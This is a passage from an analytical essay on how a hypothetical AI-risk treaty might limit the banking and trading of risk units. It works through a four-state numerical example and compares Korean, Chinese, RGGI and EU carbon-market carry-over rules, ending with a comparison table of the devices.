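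With a 10% limit, C could hold 1.9 saved units and D could hold 6, no matter how many years they saved. States could then together use at most 107.9 units in year six, for a risk of about 0.108%. Spare units above the limit would expire each December.

If states can sell unused units, total use in the first year would rise from 26 units to 92.1. D can save only 6 units, so it has a strong reason to sell the other 54 before they expire, and C would sell 12.1. A and B want 69 and would buy all 66.1. From the second year, total use would be 95, as under full reallocation. A tight limit on saving therefore prevents a dangerous peak in year six, but it can add risk in every year before that.

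### Saving tied to sales in Korea and China

South Korea has used this pressure to sell on purpose. It introduced limits on carry-over in 2017 to bring surplus allowances onto its carbon market, and later tied them to a company's net sales, meaning the allowances it has sold minus those it has bought. If a company may save $k$ allowances for each one it sells, it has to sell at least $1/(k+1)$ of its surplus to keep the rest. ICAP's *Korea Emissions Trading System (K-ETS)* gives the multiples, from which the last column follows:

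| Compliance year | Allowances a company may save per net sale | Smallest part of the surplus it must sell |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 25% |
| 2019 | 2 | 33% |
| 2020 | 1 | 50% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 2 | 33% |
| 2023 and 2024 | 1 | 50% |
| 2025 | 5 | 17% |
| 2026 | 6 | 14% |
| 2030 | 10 | 9% |

The table omits a fixed minimum that companies could save in the early years regardless of their sales. The multiple rises by one each year from 2026 to 2030.

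In 2023 the Korea Development Institute (KDI), a state research body, found that the limits on carrying over allowances had reduced demand so much that prices fell even as the country's climate targets became stricter. According to Asia Business Daily's *KDI "Emission Allowance Carryover Restrictions Should Be Gradually Eased"*, companies were buying allowances instead of investing in cleaner equipment. KDI recommended loosening the limits gradually and setting up a reserve of allowances in case companies rushed to stockpile them. The government has since moved in that direction.

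China adopted a similar rule. ICAP reports that a power company could carry forward 10,000 tonnes plus 1.5 times its net sales from 2019 to 2024. A company with a surplus of 1 million tonnes would have had to sell 396,000 to keep the other 604,000. The government voided whatever a company could neither sell nor carry forward.

Holders sold heavily, and Argus' *China's CEA prices surge on new sector carry-over rules* (2025) reports that the price fell from about 100 yuan a tonne at the start of 2025 to below 60 in late October. Some companies sold in the first half of the year to increase the amount they could save later, according to DICP's *2025年上半年碳市场运行与政策盘点* (2025). LSEG's *H1 2026 China ETS Supply, Demand & Price Update* (2026) puts the average price for 2025 at 62.36 yuan, down from 96.02 in 2024. Output from fossil fuel power plants also fell that year, as Energy Connects' *China's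 Bulk Carbon Allowances Being Offered Below Launch Prices* points out, so the rule was not the only cause. But the price rose 8.3% the day after the ministry gave steel, cement and aluminium companies a more generous base of 100,000 tonnes in November.

In July 2026 the environment ministry published a draft plan that would scrap the carry-over policy, but it is unclear whether companies could then save allowances freely or not at all. Sxcoal's *China tightens carbon market rules, cuts free quotas for power sector* says the policy is what allowed companies to save, and predicts that removing it will change how they hoard. 中财网's *碳配额收紧结转政策取消 碳价反弹窗口已开启* (2026) reports a brokerage's view that prices will recover. That makes more sense if only the limits on saving are being removed, since a ban on saving would give holders another reason to sell. The ministry issued the final plan around the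 start of September. A report for the state news agency Xinhua, *全国碳市场配额分配相关方案印发* (高, 2026), covers how companies receive and surrender allowances but does not mention carry-over.

An AI treaty has little reason to copy either country. Korea and China wanted more trade because companies short of allowances could not find sellers, but in a market for AI risk, each sale lets another dangerous project go ahead. Suppose a treaty let states save one unit for each unit they sold. C and D would sell 37 of their 74 spare units and save the other 37, and A and B would use everything they bought. Total use would rise from 26 units to 63 in the first year. A and B would probably like the rule because they could run more projects and because forced sales would lower the price they pay.

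### An expiry date

A treaty could let states save as many units as they like, but only for a limited time. If units remain valid for two years after the year of issue, C and D enter year six with the 148 units they saved in years four and five. Adding the 100 new units gives 248.

That figure is based on states using each year's new units first. If C could use its oldest units first, it would cover its annual use of 5 units with those close to expiring and keep more of the newer ones. It would then have 38 saved units in year six instead of 28, and the total would be 258.

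The choice of expiry date matters more. Korea set 2026 as the final year of use for all the allowances it issued from 2021 to 2025. If an AI treaty set year six as the final year in the same way, C and D would have twelve months to use or sell their 370 units. States could still use 470 units that year, and the deadline would give them a reason to do so. With a rolling date, only one year's savings would expire at a time.

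An expiry date also lowers the value of a saved unit, although it is hard to say by how much. In China, companies earn offset credits by cutting emissions outside the carbon market. In the first half of 2025, these credits cost over 20% more than allowances, even though companies can use them for no more than 5% of their emissions. DICP suggests that one reason may be that the credits had no expiry date, while companies could carry over allowances only within limits.

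Governments can postpone expiry dates when holders complain. Korea extended the validity of its own offset credits from three years to five, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *South Korea*.

### A discount on saved units

A discount makes a saved unit count for less than a new one. If the treaty halves each unit once, when the state saves it, 370 units become 185 and states can use 285 in year six. If it halves the whole balance every year, C and D have 71.7 units after five years, and their savings can never exceed 74. States can then use about 172 in year six.

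One argument for a discount is that saved units may become more dangerous, but halving them would be exactly right only if each unit became twice as dangerous. A discount also makes restraint less attractive. If saved units were halved, B's government would postpone a project only if next year's project was worth more than twice as much per unit.

An American programme for nitrogen oxides, which ran in eastern states from 2003 to 2008, discounted saved allowances only when they exceeded 10% of the coming season's budget. Each company could then use a small part of its savings at full value, but had to give up two allowances per ton for the rest. Under this formula, C and D could use 10 of their 370 units at full value and the other 360 at half value, so states could use 290 units in year six. A state with modest savings loses nothing as long as other states save little too, but here C's units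 would lose value because D had saved so many.

### A common reserve with a ceiling

Unused units could instead go into a reserve that the secretariat holds for all members, and any units above a fixed ceiling would be deleted. This resembles the EU's Market Stability Reserve and the 700 million limit that its legislators agreed in 2026. Korea is also setting up a reserve, which will hold 85 million allowances for 2026 to 2030, or about 3.4% of the total cap, but the government sets these aside at the start rather than collecting unused allowances from companies.

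With a ceiling of 100 units, the reserve holds 74 after one year and reaches the ceiling after two. By the end of year five, the secretariat has deleted 270 units. If it released the whole reserve in year six, states could use 200 units that year. A release limit of 10 units a year would reduce this further, to 110.

D would object that it no longer controls its savings. The treaty could give contributors first refusal on any units released, in proportion to what they had put in, so that D could claim 81% of them. Without this right, the reserve would amount to delayed reallocation, and A and B would press for a release whenever their developers ran short of units.

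### Retiring part of every transfer

A treaty can also let states trade freely but cancel a fraction of the allowances in each sale. The Paris Agreement's Article 6.4 credit market has a small version of this rule. Its registry cancels at least 2% of credits when it issues them, so that trading slightly lowers global emissions instead of only moving them between countries.

If the secretariat deletes 25% of every transfer and C and D sell all 74 of their spare units, A and B receive 55.5. Total use is 81.5 units, for a risk of 0.0815% a year, compared with 95 units under full reallocation. The secretariat deletes 18.5 units but use falls by only 13.5, because A and B would have left 5 of the 74 unused under full reallocation.

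A rate of 2% would achieve nothing in the example, because A and B would buy 70.4 units, lose 1.4 and still have the 69 they want. The rate would have to exceed about 6.8% to stop any project, and the drafters would not know that threshold in advance.

The deduction works like a tax. A pays for four units and can use three, so if the price stays the same, each usable unit costs a third more. The higher cost would stop some of A's least valuable projects. But A's developers could avoid the deduction by moving a project to D and using D's units there, because no units would be transferred between states. To prevent this, the treaty would have to apply the deduction to foreign-owned projects as if D had sold the units to the developer's home state.

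### Later caps that shrink with the bank

All of these rules take something from a holder that saves or sells its allowances. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a group of north-eastern American states that cap carbon dioxide from power plants, lowered its future caps instead and let companies keep every allowance they had saved. By 2021 companies had saved about 95.5 million. RGGI's *Third Adjustment for Banked Allowances Announcement* (2021) explains that the states subtracted the same number from their next five annual caps, about 19.1 million a year. This reduced the 2021 cap from 119.8 million to 100.7 million tons.

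The count and the adjustment left out an estimated 1.5 million older allowances that the states still held and might distribute later.

Companies also still have saved allowances. Resources' *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative Will See Improvements* puts the more recent private bank at about 67 million tons, but the states plan no further adjustment. RGGI's updated model rule lowers the 2027 cap from 75.7 million tons under the previous rule to 69.8 million, and companies can still use their saved allowances. If they still had 67 million tons' worth at the start of 2027, they could emit almost twice that year's cap.

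Suppose the AI treaty used the RGGI method after year five. C and D have saved 370 units, so the secretariat subtracts 74 from each of the next five caps and issues 26 units a year. From year six to year ten, states can use 500 units in total, the same as if nobody had saved any. But the peak remains high, because states could use 396 of those units in year six alone.

Dividing the cut would be difficult. If every share shrinks in proportion, A's falls from 4 units to about 1 and B's from 17 to 4.4, although neither has saved any units. The treaty could instead take the cut from the savers, leaving C with 5 new units a year and D with none. Over those five years, D would have the same number of units as if its old ones had lapsed. Its only gain would be the freedom to choose when to use them. If the secretariat made this adjustment every year, D would lose that freedom too, and the rule would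 have the same effect as lapse.

### Whether more rules mean more gaming

Critics of the mixed position can argue that every added rule can be exploited and renegotiated. Korea's multiple has changed six times between the allowances for 2018 and those for 2026, although the government had planned some of the changes. China gave new industries softer terms within months of adding them to the market, and proposed scrapping the whole policy the following year.

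Some rules are also easy to evade. Korea does not apply the net-sales condition to companies that are short of allowances. If a treaty copied both the rule and the exemption, D could sell 30 units to A on the understanding that A would save them and sell them back later. D would get credit for the sale and could save its other 30, so all 60 units would still be saved.

But a single simple rule would not prevent renegotiation, since governments fought for years over Kyoto's unlimited carry-over before they agreed on the Doha reserve. Some limits are also hard to evade. Under the 10% limit, D might store surplus units with A and B, which have no savings of their own. The four states together could still carry over only 10 units, so the total for year six would rise from 107.9 units to at most 110.

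The objection is therefore much stronger against rules that depend on what a holder does, such as selling, than against flat percentages. A treaty could limit carry-over to 10% and delete 25% of each transfer. Total use would then be about 76 units in the first year and 81.5 after that, and states could never use more than 110 in one year. Small savings would also make renegotiation less dangerous. The members could agree that new rules apply only to units issued afterwards, so nobody would have a reason to dump old ones before a vote. That promise would add little risk if states had saved only 10 units, though it could be reckless if they had saved 370.

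The table compares the devices one at a time. The limits for year six assume no earlier sales.

| Device | Realised risk | Holder's claim | Incentive to use or sell early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% limit on carry-over | At most 0.108% in year six, but up to 0.095% in earlier years if states can sell | Up to 10% of one year's share | Strong for units above the limit |
| One unit saved per unit sold | 0.063% in the first year, up from 0.026% | Half the surplus, if the holder sells the other half | Strong, because a state has to sell in order to save |
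| Two-year expiry | At most 0.248% in year six | Full value for two years, then nothing | Weak at first, strong in the final year |
| Halving saved units once | At most 0.285% in year six | Half the units saved | Strong unless a unit's value is likely to double |
| Common reserve with a ceiling of 100 | At most 0.2% in year six | None, or first refusal on releases | Strong, because the holder loses control of unused units |
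| Deleting 25% of each transfer | 0.0815% a year, instead of 0.095% | Full value for its own projects, less for sale | None by itself, and sales become less attractive |
| Cutting later caps by the amount saved | At most 0.396% in year six, with no increase over years six to ten together | All saved units, but fewer new ones | Weak if all states share the cut, strong if savers bear it |
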